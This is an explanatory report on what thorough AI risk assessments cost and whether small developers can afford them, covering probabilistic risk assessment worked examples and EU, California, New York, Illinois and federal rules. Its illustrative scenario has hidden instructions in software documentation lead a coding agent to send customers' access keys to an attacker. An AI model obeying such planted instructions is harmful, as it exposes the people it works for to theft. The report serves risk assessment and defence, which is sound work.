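# The cost of thorough AI risk assessments and whether smaller developers can afford them

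## What a thorough risk assessment involves and which developers are small

In a risk assessment of an AI system, developers identify how the system could cause harm, judge how likely and how severe each harm would be, and record their reasons. They do this before they release a model or a product that runs on one, and often again when they change it. The work requires specialists in AI and in the field where the harm would occur, such as computer security or biology. It also requires test runs and sometimes a review by people outside the company. A company with thousands of employees can dedicate a permanent team to this work, but many companies that release AI systems are far too small to do so.

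In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapted one of the most demanding risk assessment methods, used in nuclear power and aerospace, for AI. They consider the deeper versions of their method right where the stakes are high, but list as a limitation that the resources required can be "prohibitive" when a decision is urgent or an organisation has little spare capacity. *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, on the PRA for AI project's website, says more mildly that thorough assessments need significant time and expertise, which may be a challenge for smaller organisations or rapid development cycles. Neither passage gives hours or a price. The method's designers have good reason to recommend it, so their concession carries some weight, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the workbook that assessors fill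 in was still an alpha version in its first user tests.

Developers report a similar shortage. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who build agentic products (systems that take actions for a user as well as answer questions), lists a lack of resources for risk assessment among their challenges. Knowledge is one of the resources they lack. Their awareness of risk depended on their own judgement, experience with earlier kinds of AI and whatever their organisation happened to know, and a bigger budget would not fix that immediately.

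### Risk, and the ways of looking for it

For example, a firm of 20 people might be about to release a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read a customer's software, write changes to it and run commands on the customer's machines. The agent holds the customer's passwords and access keys so that it can do this work.

Risk has two meanings in the international standards. ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management in organisations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good effects as well as bad ones. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for safety standards, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives priority to the safety definition for AI. That definition suits the coding-agent firm, which has to find out how its product might harm other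 people. Likelihood is the chance that a harm happens within a stated period, such as a year. Severity is the size of the harm, in deaths, dollars or some other unit.

A risk scenario describes one chain of events that leads from a property of the system to a harm. In one scenario for the coding agent, an attacker hides instructions in the documentation of a free software package. The agent reads the page while working for a customer, and the safety filter fails to catch the instructions. The agent follows them and sends the customer's access keys to the attacker, who uses them to steal.

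The agent's skill at running commands is only one link in that chain. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, treats capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves. The amount of harm depends on who attacks and how well the target defends itself.

Developers can gather evidence about such chains in several ways. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, the firm might give the agent 200 programming tasks and count how often it deletes a file that it should have left alone. (The standards also use the term "risk evaluation", but for the step of deciding whether a risk is acceptable.) In red teaming, people or programs attack the agent to try to make it misbehave. Both kinds of test can prove that a weakness exists, but they are less useful for ruling one out. Wisakanto and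 colleagues point out that a failed attack does not prove that the weakness is absent, and the testers may not have tried hard enough.

An audit checks whether a developer's systems and practices meet some standard of safety or responsibility. External auditors are more independent than internal ones but struggle to get the same access. Wisakanto and colleagues write that audits also become prohibitively resource-intensive when they aim to cover an advanced system thoroughly. A developer therefore can't avoid the cost problem by choosing a different method.

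Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) breaks routes to harm into steps and gives each a probability, or a band of probabilities, and a severity. Jackson and colleagues trace it to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study's engineers split a catastrophic failure into smaller events, estimated the chance of each one and combined the results. They could do this because a reactor has parts whose failure rates engineers can measure or model. A language model is harder to divide into such parts, so the AI version of the method uses broad bands and relies on written argument where a nuclear engineer would consult failure records.

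### What a probability band adds to a pass or fail

Suppose a red team gets hidden instructions past the coding agent's safety filter in 30% of its attempts. (Wisakanto and colleagues use a 30% success rate against a filter as an illustration.) If the firm allows at most 5%, the agent fails. The firm then knows that the filter needs work, but not how bad a release would be.

To find that out, an assessor puts the 30% into a chain. In its simplest form the chain is a product of three terms:

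P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given the misuse)

The coding agent clearly has the capability, so the first term is 1. Suppose specialists estimate a 1 in 5 chance of one serious attempt on a customer within the year. Multiplying that by the red team's 30% gives a 0.06 probability of misuse. If 1 in 50 such key thefts leads to losses above $10 million, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.0012, or a little over 1 in 1,000. All these figures are illustrative.

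The last digits of 0.0012 are unreliable, but the assessor only needs to pick a likelihood band, in this case 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Severity has six levels, from $10 million in damage or one death to global catastrophe. A standard table converts each pair of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. The table below applies that scale to three versions of the agent.

| Version of the agent | Attempts that pass the filter | Test result (pass mark 5%) | Likelihood band for one year | Severity | Risk level |
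|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filter, ordinary customers | 30% | Fail | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10 million or more | 3 |
| Better filter, ordinary customers | 3% | Pass | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10 million or more | 2 |
| Better filter, a large payment network | 3% | Pass | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $7 billion or more | 4 |

The agent at the payment network passes its test but still has a higher risk level than the agent that failed, because a break-in there would cost 700 times as much. A pass mark on the filter does not reflect that difference. Losses too small for the severity scale can also matter to a small firm. A theft of $300,000 from one customer might ruin both the firm and the customer, but it would not reach the scale's lowest level.

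The bands do not remove the guesswork. If the specialists had put the chance of an attempt at 1 in 7, the failing agent would have fallen into the next band down. The 30% also applies to a single attempt, and attackers can try again. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) deals with this by separately estimating how often a sequence of events begins, how likely it is to run to completion, and how much harm results. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that for the most serious scenarios, there is no record of outcomes to check the estimates against. The assessment gives a firm a ranking of its risks, with written reasons that others can dispute.

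In the example, the red team supplied only one of the numbers. The chance of an attempt, and the chance that a theft of keys leads to a $10 million loss, have to come from expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probability estimates from specialists when data are missing. Jackson and colleagues describe elicitation as often costly and time-consuming, and their workshop participants thought that experts who knew the field of harm deeply and also understood AI well enough were especially rare. A firm of 20 can run a set of automated tests overnight, but it probably employs nobody who could estimate how often criminals try to steal access keys.

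Large developers do not routinely do this kind of analysis either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they usually test a new model before release and add safeguards if it may have crossed a capability threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its tests had found no definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant threshold for weapons knowledge. The company could not rule out that further testing would find such evidence, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. But the threshold concerns what the model can do, not how likely it is to cause harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the safety frameworks of 12 providers a median score of 17% on risk analysis and evaluation. OpenAI scored highest, at 28%. No provider expressed the risk it would tolerate as a product of severity and probability. A small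 firm without a full PRA therefore falls short of a standard that the richest developers' written frameworks had not met by the end of 2025.

### One bill, two sizes of firm

Much of the cost of a risk assessment is fixed, meaning that it stays about the same whatever the size of the firm or model. Somebody has to learn how the coding agent works, build a safe place to attack it, write the scenarios and find the specialists, and these jobs take just as long for a firm with few employees.

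For a sense of scale, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that the lightest of its four levels of outside audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, for an engagement of several weeks to a few months. The paper attaches very high uncertainty to the figure, and it has frontier AI in mind, so the coding-agent firm might never face such a bill. But take the lower end and divide it by the payroll:

- Firm with 20 staff: $300,000 ÷ 20 = $15,000 per employee.
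- Firm with 2,000 staff: $300,000 ÷ 2,000 = $150 per employee.

This calculation does not show what either firm can afford, because head count is a crude measure of money and a company with 20 staff may have wealthy investors. But the hundredfold gap explains why a requirement that a large developer would hardly notice can take up a good part of a small one's year.

### Three different smaller developers

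A smaller developer is one with little revenue and few staff. The term causes a good deal of confusion because it doesn't describe what the developer's models can do. The coding-agent firm could be in any of three positions, depending on which model its product uses.

A small developer may have trained a weak model that only completes lines of code. Such a model lacks the abilities that most of the grave scenarios require. If there is good evidence that it cannot plan a break-in, every scenario that needs this ability becomes very unlikely, and Wisakanto and colleagues accept such evidence as grounds for a low risk estimate. Screening, a short first check on whether a fuller assessment is needed, may be enough. A weak model can still do damage, though. Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish harm through competence, where a system succeeds at something nobody wanted, from harm through incompetence,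 where it fails at something people relied on. A poor coding model could cause the second kind of harm if a hospital trusted it with its dosing software.

Or the firm may have trained a highly capable model. This no longer requires a leading laboratory's resources, because later developers can use published methods and train on the outputs of stronger models, which spares them much of the leaders' trial and error. Citing a 2024 analysis, Wisakanto and colleagues put closed models only slightly ahead of open ones and warned that dangerous capabilities could spread quickly from the leading models to widely accessible systems. If the firm releases its model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run its parameters, other people can remove the safeguards and the firm cannot take the model back. Several laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training,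 to decide which developers have heavier duties. The severity scale measures harm in deaths and dollars, which having fewer employees does not reduce.

The firm may also be using another company's model. It might fine-tune that model, which means training it further on examples the firm chooses, or leave it unchanged and connect it to tools. The supplier has presumably tested the original, and the firm can use those results as evidence, but they don't cover the firm's changes. PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* names fine-tuning that alters a model's behaviour as one of the events that can set off a chain of harm. Tools matter just as much. The poisoned documentation scenario depends on the customer's access keys, which exist only in the finished product, so no test of the model alone would have involved them. The firm may also not know how the supplier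 built or trained the model, and Wisakanto and colleagues warn that such restricted access can significantly limit the quality of an assessment.

Whether each of these developers can pay for a thorough assessment is a separate question from whether its system needs one. The firm with the weak model may be unable to pay and lose little by going without. A firm of the same size with a highly capable model has no more money, but the scenarios it leaves unexamined may include some that would kill hundreds of people. For the firm that builds on another's model, both answers depend on how much of the supplier's work it can see and rely on, and on what its own changes have added.

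## What the law asks of developers of different sizes

A developer budgeting for a risk assessment first needs to know whether any law requires one. By late 2026, four laws in the EU and the United States dealt directly with the gravest risks of general-purpose models: the EU's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Congress was also considering a federal bill. Under all five, coverage depends on the amount of computation used to train a model. Under the state laws and the federal bill, it also depends on the developer's revenue, and the bill takes spending into account as well.

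| Law | Basic duties apply to | Heavier duties apply to | Outside review | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10^23 operations | Models above 10^25 operations | Independent evaluators, under the Code of Practice | Duties began August 2, 2025; enforcement a year later |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 | Those with revenue above $500 million | No compulsory audit | In force since January 1, 2026 |
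| New York RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10^26 | Those with revenue above $500 million | No compulsory audit | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of models above 10^26 | Those with revenue above $500 million | Yearly audit from January 1, 2028 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above 10^26 | Two higher tiers, set by revenue and AI spending | Yearly audit; licensed verifier for the top tier | A bill, under revision |

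### The EU: the same threshold for every firm

According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, a developer whose general-purpose model took more than 10^23 operations to train must meet transparency duties and comply with EU copyright law. Above 10^25 operations, EU law treats the model as posing systemic risk, which covers large-scale threats to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. Neither threshold depends on the developer's revenue or number of staff.

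A duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks could require anywhere from a week to a year of work. The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to make the duty more specific. Regulators presume that a developer that follows the Code complies with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign has to prove compliance another way, which is probably harder for a firm without a legal department.

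The Code's safety chapter requires something closer to a full risk assessment than any of the state laws do. The developer must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks, write risk scenarios, test the model, and estimate how likely and severe each harm would be. It must then compare the estimates with limits it set in advance, and may release the model only if every risk is acceptable. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the estimates may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. A developer can therefore follow the Code without a probabilistic risk assessment, although the scenarios and severity estimates would give it much of the information it needs for one.

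The developer must also finish its safety framework at least two weeks before launch, send the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) an unredacted copy within five business days, and keep its risk records for ten years. It must repeat the full assessment when the model's use or its integration into other systems changes substantially.

Small firms get little relief from this. Small and medium-sized enterprises, and the slightly larger companies that the EU calls small midcaps, may ask the AI Office for help with monitoring a model after release. That help could be useful, because the monitoring includes giving enough independent evaluators free access to the model. But a firm of 20 people with a model above the 10^25 threshold still has to go through the same steps as Google. Separately, the Code's documentation commitments do not apply to free and open-source models unless they carry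 systemic risk.

CSET and the overview both described the rules as of July 2025. The EU has since amended the Act through its 2026 Omnibus, a package of changes to its digital laws, so a firm should check the dates and the concessions for small firms against the current text. The original timetable gave developers until August 2, 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2, 2025.

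### Three states: compute first, then revenue

California's SB 53 set the pattern for the other two states. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. It covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The severity scale in the previous section started at $10 million, so even a developer subject to every duty under SB 53 could leave large harms out of the work the law requires.

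Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report's seven items include the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the developer, but not a risk assessment. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees who raise safety concerns.

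The law requires much more of large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics, including how they set capability thresholds, use third parties to assess risk, and secure their model weights. Their transparency reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from their internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law lets developers decide how thorough these assessments are. A company can comply by using the capability thresholds that most large developers already use, without estimating any probabilities.

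The penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers. A small frontier developer that skipped its transparency report would break the law, but the state's attorney general could not fine it under this provision. The whistleblower section, however, lets employees sue a frontier developer of any size that retaliates against them, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

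New York amended its law to nearly match California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the RAISE Act the legislature first passed applied to models above 10^26 operations with compute costs of more than $100 million. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would follow. Those amendments replaced the cost test with California's $500 million revenue test and, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports, cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A well-funded start-up with no sales would have faced the full duties under the first version but has only the basic ones under the amended act.

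The amended text of New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) still differs from California's law in a few ways that matter to a small developer. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also exempts accredited New York universities when they do academic research. Large developers must file a disclosure statement and share the cost of running the new oversight office, which may consider further reporting requirements.

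Illinois went further in July 2026 and became the first state to require independent audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from January 1, 2027. The framework and yearly audit requirements take effect a year later. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on its findings. It checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework, so a developer with a shallow framework could pass as long as it followed that framework.

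Lawyers disagree on how much trouble the differences cause. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. The first description seems more accurate for a small frontier developer, because it can prepare one transparency report and work to the shortest deadline. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, has argued that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most. But his examples came from online safety and age verification, and very few small businesses will ever train a model with 10^26 operations.

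### The federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. It has the same 10^26 starting point as the state laws, but the tiers above that depend on spending as well as revenue. In the text of U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), both figures are totals for the preceding 36 months and include affiliates:

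- A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending.
- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending.

Developers in the lowest tier would publish transparency reports and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also publish a framework, undergo a yearly compliance audit, register, and regularly summarise risks from internal use. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which would report at least every six months.

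An auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, while a verifier judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. This comes closer than the other American texts to requiring the reasoning behind a probabilistic risk assessment, and it would apply only to the richest companies.

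The bill's penalties are harsher than those in the state laws and would apply to frontier developers of any size. A developer that broke the transparency and reporting rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office also describes emergency orders that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend any frontier developer's work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

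None of this is law, and the text is changing. The July version would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan released a new summary under which state laws that are more protective would survive, but the full text was not public as of November 29 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

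### Three firms under these rules

If a 30-person firm uses 10^21 operations to fine-tune an open model that was originally trained with 2 × 10^25, it adds one part in 20,000 to the training compute. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a firm that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. This firm's modification is far below that threshold. In the United States, none of the state laws applies because the combined total is below 10^26 operations.

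American law is less clear if the original model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The state laws count the compute used in the original training run as well as in later fine-tuning, so one could read them as making every fine-tuner of a large open model a frontier developer. The definitions in California and New York make that reading unlikely, because they cover a person who "has used, or intends to use" the necessary compute, and this firm has used almost none. The definitions in Illinois and the federal bill lack that phrase. Their natural reading is the same, but a firm building on a very large open model should ask a lawyer. It should also ask the original developer for documentation. A signatory of the Code must normally provide this within 14 days of a request from a firm building on its model, though open models without systemic risk are exempt.

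The 30-person firm therefore probably doesn't have to carry out a catastrophic-risk assessment under any of these texts. It may still have duties under other laws, which SB 53 expressly leaves in place, and its product can still do the same kind of damage as the coding agent in the previous section.

The second firm is a well-funded start-up that earns $5 million a year. It trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, spends $150 million on the computing, and has spent $1.5 billion on AI development over three years. California requires it to publish the seven-item report, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York and Illinois will add shorter deadlines but won't require it to have a framework or an audit. The first version of the RAISE Act would have covered this firm because of its compute costs.

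The same start-up's model is at ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. To offer it in the EU, the firm must evaluate the model and assess its risks before release. If the firm signs the Code, it must also write the scenarios and estimates. If it stays out of the EU market, it has no specific legal duty to assess catastrophic risks, even though its model is as large as those of the leading laboratories.

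The federal bill would not change that immediately. The start-up has spent more than $1 billion, but its three-year revenue is $15 million and the large tier requires more than $50 million. A laboratory could spend $5 billion of its investors' money and stay in the lowest tier as long as it sold very little. If the start-up's sales grew to $20 million a year, it would enter the large tier after three years and need a framework and a yearly audit.

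The third firm had $600 million in revenue last year. If it only sells software that runs on other companies' models, the state laws do not apply to it, whatever its size. If it has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it is a large frontier developer in all three states. California already requires it to have a published framework, and New York will from January 2027. Illinois requires it to file its disclosure statement by January 2027 and hire an auditor in 2028.

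The federal bill would place that firm in the lowest tier because it spent only $800 million on AI over three years, and firms in that tier need neither a framework nor an audit. The July version would probably also have overridden the Illinois audit requirement, leaving the firm under less scrutiny than before. The November version is meant to prevent that.

### Money or hazard as the trigger

The first two firms illustrate a dispute over whether a legal duty should depend on what a developer can pay or on how much damage its model could do.

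People who prefer money as the trigger for legal duties start from fixed costs. The opinion newsletter amuse on X (2026) argues that a company with $5 billion in revenue can absorb delays and keep a scarce assessor on retainer, while a laboratory of 12 engineers with a better model cannot. Applying the same rules to both can then protect established companies from competition. The newsletter acknowledges that the FRONTIER Act's tiers would spare such a laboratory from hiring a licensed verifier. Its objection is stronger against emergency orders, which could reach developers of any size. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, but the newsletter predicts that investors and engineers would leave a small firm in the meantime.

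Revenue is also easier for outsiders to check than training compute or capability. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider whether a developer can tell in advance that a law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether other people can verify the result. Revenue is simple to test and verify because companies already keep accounts. A developer can plan its training compute in advance, but outsiders have trouble confirming the figure. Capability is most closely tied to the hazard, but it does worst on these criteria because nobody knows what a model can do until somebody has trained and tested it. A small firm might therefore have to pay for an evaluation to find out whether the law requires one.

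A related proposal is to regulate the company rather than the model, as the upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act partly do. Much of the danger depends on how well a company guards its weights, what it lets its models do internally, and whether staff can object to a release. A company could also avoid a compute threshold by training several models just below it, or by improving a model with methods that use little compute, but its total spending would still reflect the effort. However, the bill counts money spent on security and evaluation towards the $1 billion threshold, so a company close to it would move nearer to heavier duties by testing its models more. Excluding safety spending from the total would fix this, but companies would then have a reason to label as much spending as possible as safety.

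The case for basing requirements on hazard is simpler, because having few employees does not make a developer's model any safer. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage criticized a target in the EU's draft under which large companies would devote 10% of their research hours to exploratory safety research, while small firms and purely open-source developers would devote none. He could find no safety reason for the difference. He thought the treatment of open models was backwards, because a company that serves a model through its own interface can still change it or shut it off. The final Code has since replaced the draft he reviewed, but the same criticism applies to SB 53's seven-item report.

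In its findings for SB 53, California's legislature says the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It adds that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

One reply from defenders of money thresholds is that a poor firm cannot train a frontier model. Brundage agrees that bigger companies generally have bigger and riskier models, but he objects to writing that loose correlation into law. The reply is mostly right for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it undermines the revenue test, because a start-up that can spend $150 million on computing can pay for a risk assessment even if it has no customers. Spending is a better measure of a firm's ability to pay, and the FRONTIER Act weakens that measure by requiring revenue as well. Below 10^26 operations the reply is less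 convincing, because developers who learn from stronger models need less compute to reach the same abilities.

Incident reports are useful, but they arrive after something has gone wrong, which weakens the argument that the basic duties will give the authorities enough warning. In the three states, a theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The federal bill would drop that condition.

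Lawmakers can also adjust the thresholds as the risk changes. California's yearly review may recommend raising or lowering them. The federal regulator could only raise them, even though the bill directs it to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. If smaller models became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover their developers.

Hazard triggers also become harder to use as dangerous abilities spread. Brundage asks what regulators should do if more and more models pose systemic risks. They could raise the threshold and ignore some of these models, or supervise a growing number of developers. He thinks society will eventually have to become resilient to models that once counted as systemic risks. That may be right, but it gives little guidance on how to treat a small developer's upcoming release.

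On balance, the case is stronger for using a model's hazard, rather than its developer's size, to decide whether anyone should examine it at all. A developer's lack of money is a good reason to give it help or more time. The EU does roughly this, though it offers little help. The American states, for now, use size instead. California has not settled which companies to cover, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

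## Counting the hours in a probabilistic assessment

The laws don't specify how long a risk assessment should take, but a firm that has to free staff for one needs an estimate. The PRA for AI workbook is a good starting point for a probabilistic assessment because it lays out the work step by step. It is a spreadsheet with a user guide, which PRA for AI first released in October 2024 and revised a month later. Wisakanto and colleagues describe each step in detail but don't say how many hours assessors need. The hours in this section are therefore illustrative, but the number of items to assess comes from the workbook's list.

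### From an empty log to a set of scenarios

The assessors first describe the system in ten fields of the log, including the version, the period the probabilities will cover, and how much access the assessors have to the model. The engineer who built the coding agent in the first section could probably fill in most of these fields in an afternoon. The scope they enter can lengthen every later step, because an assessment may cover one build or a whole product line, including versions that don't exist yet. The assessors must also record their assumptions about the system's training, safeguards and connections. If the agent runs on another company's model, the engineer may not know enough to do this, and somebody will have to question the supplier or run tests.

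Next the assessors scan a taxonomy, a structured list of the places where harm could start or end. PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* has four categories: the system's capabilities, its knowledge, its "affordances" (what its surroundings allow it to do, such as through tools and access rights), and who or what could be harmed. These categories contain ten groups, which together have 61 aspects. For example, the "agency" group has six aspects, including autonomy and situational awareness.

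For each item, the assessors imagine that this one property of the system is as strong as it could plausibly be, while everything else stays the same. They then look for harms that this change makes possible. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis. For the coding agent's access rights, the assessors might imagine a customer who gives the agent an administrator password for every machine in the company.

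The list ranges from software engineering to ecosystem processes, and no team of four will know all of it. A security engineer could assess access rights quickly but have nothing useful to say about "collective psychology and epistemics". The taxonomy also has two finer levels, clusters of hazards and individual hazards, but the designers gave only examples for these. Assessors have to add the hazards that fit their own system, using incident databases, catalogues of known cyberattack techniques and specialists' advice.

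Wisakanto and colleagues chose this breadth deliberately because they prefer a mediocre answer to the right question over an excellent answer to the wrong one. A firm that worries only about stolen passwords will therefore spend much of its time on matters it had never considered. Some of that time will be wasted, but the firm can't tell which part until it has done the work.

Writing the scenarios probably takes the longest. Assessors can work forward from a property of the system or backward from a harm. For the poisoned documentation in the first section, someone who knows the product and someone who knows how such attacks happen would have to write the scenario together. Every extra step in a scenario needs its own evidence and estimate.

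The workbook does not set a number of scenarios for each item, so the assessors stop when they think they have covered enough, and record why. This makes the number of scenarios hard to predict, and with it most of the budget.

### Severity and likelihood

Each scenario then gets one of six severity levels. Measured in deaths, the levels begin at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million. The designers set these boundaries by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers and rounding the results: 21, then 21 × 34 = 714, then 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on. The levels therefore widen towards the top, so assessors of a very grave harm need to estimate deaths only to the right order of magnitude, and sometimes less precisely.

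The assessment covers seven dimensions of harm: deaths, damage in dollars, geopolitical effects, economic disruption, lost jobs, environmental damage and social disruption. For a theft, assessors need to estimate little more than the damage in dollars. If the scenario is an AI system damaging public trust, they must argue why the harm resembles riots in several cities rather than one large protest, and that argument may take longer than the rest of the entry.

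The likelihood scale has nine levels. The highest runs from 1 in 10 to certainty, and each level below it is ten times less likely, down to 1 in 100 million. The lowest level covers events rarer than 1 in a trillion, such as provably impossible ones. No level covers estimates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, so a cautious assessor would round them up.

The paper also lists familiar events to help assessors calibrate their judgement, but some are listed at the wrong probability level. One example for the level between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 is rolling a double six three times in a row. The chance of that is (1/36)³, or 1 in 46,656, which belongs two levels lower. Mistakes like this are easy to fix, and an alpha version will have some, but a team should still set aside an hour or two to check the examples before relying on them.

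### One scenario, worked through

Suppose the coding-agent firm fears that a customer will use its agent to carry out a ransomware attack. In this scenario, the customer has the agent find an unreported flaw in a widely used accounting program and write code to exploit it. The customer then spreads ransomware through the flaw and causes at least $200 million in damage, the threshold for the second severity level. The assessment covers one year. Estimating each of the three terms in the formula from the first section requires different people and evidence.

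- **P(capability exists) = 0.4.** The agent has found flaws of this kind in older programs, but the firm's testers can't say whether it would succeed against current ones. They put the chance at 40%.
- **P(misuse | exists) = 0.1.** The firm has 200 customers, and a specialist in cybercrime thinks that 1 in 2,000 customers would try this in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)²⁰⁰, or about 10%.
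- **P(harm | misuse) = 0.05.** A specialist in ransomware thinks that 1 attempt in 20 would spread far enough to cause $200 million in damage before the software's maker fixed the flaw.

P(harmful scenario) = 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.002

A chance of 1 in 500 falls in the level between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Combined with the second severity level, it gives a risk level of 4 on the scale from 0 to 9. The assessors may enter the scenario again at another severity, because the same attack could cause $10 million in damage much more often than $200 million.

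Almost all the work goes into estimating the three inputs, since multiplying them takes seconds. The firm can use the formula to find out which input to spend more time on. If further tests proved that the agent had the capability, the first term would rise to 1 and the product to 0.005. The likelihood level would not change, so the risk level would remain 4. More testing would change the risk level only if it brought the first term below 0.2, which would require good evidence that the agent lacks the capability.

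Growth in sales would matter more. With 2,000 customers, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 63%, the product would be almost 0.013, and the risk level would rise to 5. The firm would have to redo this part of the assessment even if it had not changed the model.

The formula is a simplification. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that one step can affect the chance of later steps, and that assessors must consider how often an opportunity arises. A customer who knows the agent is good at this work is more likely to try and to succeed. If assessors ignore this link when they estimate each term, they will probably understate the risk.

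For every scenario, the assessors also record their assumptions, the quality of their evidence, possible biases, and how much the result would change if a critical assumption were wrong. In the example, the log would have to explain where the figure of 1 in 2,000 came from. Writing this explanation is tedious, and a tired team will be tempted to skip it, but without it reviewers can't dispute the figure and next year's assessors can't update it.

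### Interactions, disagreements and the report card

Some harms arise only from a combination of properties. A coding agent, for example, poses fairly little risk unless it can both run commands and access passwords. In the fuller versions of the method, assessors use a matrix to check every pair of items and add a separate scenario for each pair that creates or worsens a risk.

The number of pairs among n items is n(n − 1)/2, so ten groups make 45 pairs and 61 aspects make 1,830. Assessors have twice as many interactions to examine if they also consider direction, since autonomy might worsen a weakness in access rights differently than the reverse. There are 35,990 combinations of three aspects, and Wisakanto and colleagues don't expect anyone to go through them one by one. They recommend using catalogues of known and imagined threats for combinations of three or more.

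Once the assessors have covered the list, they return to the entries on which they disagree. One person can complete the workbook, but its designers strongly recommend a team. The procedure is an adaptation of the Delphi technique, in which specialists first make estimates separately, then compare their reasons and revise. Suppose four assessors have rated the ransomware scenario:

| Assessor | Capability exists | Misuse | Harm of $200 million or more | Product | Risk level |
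|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 4 |
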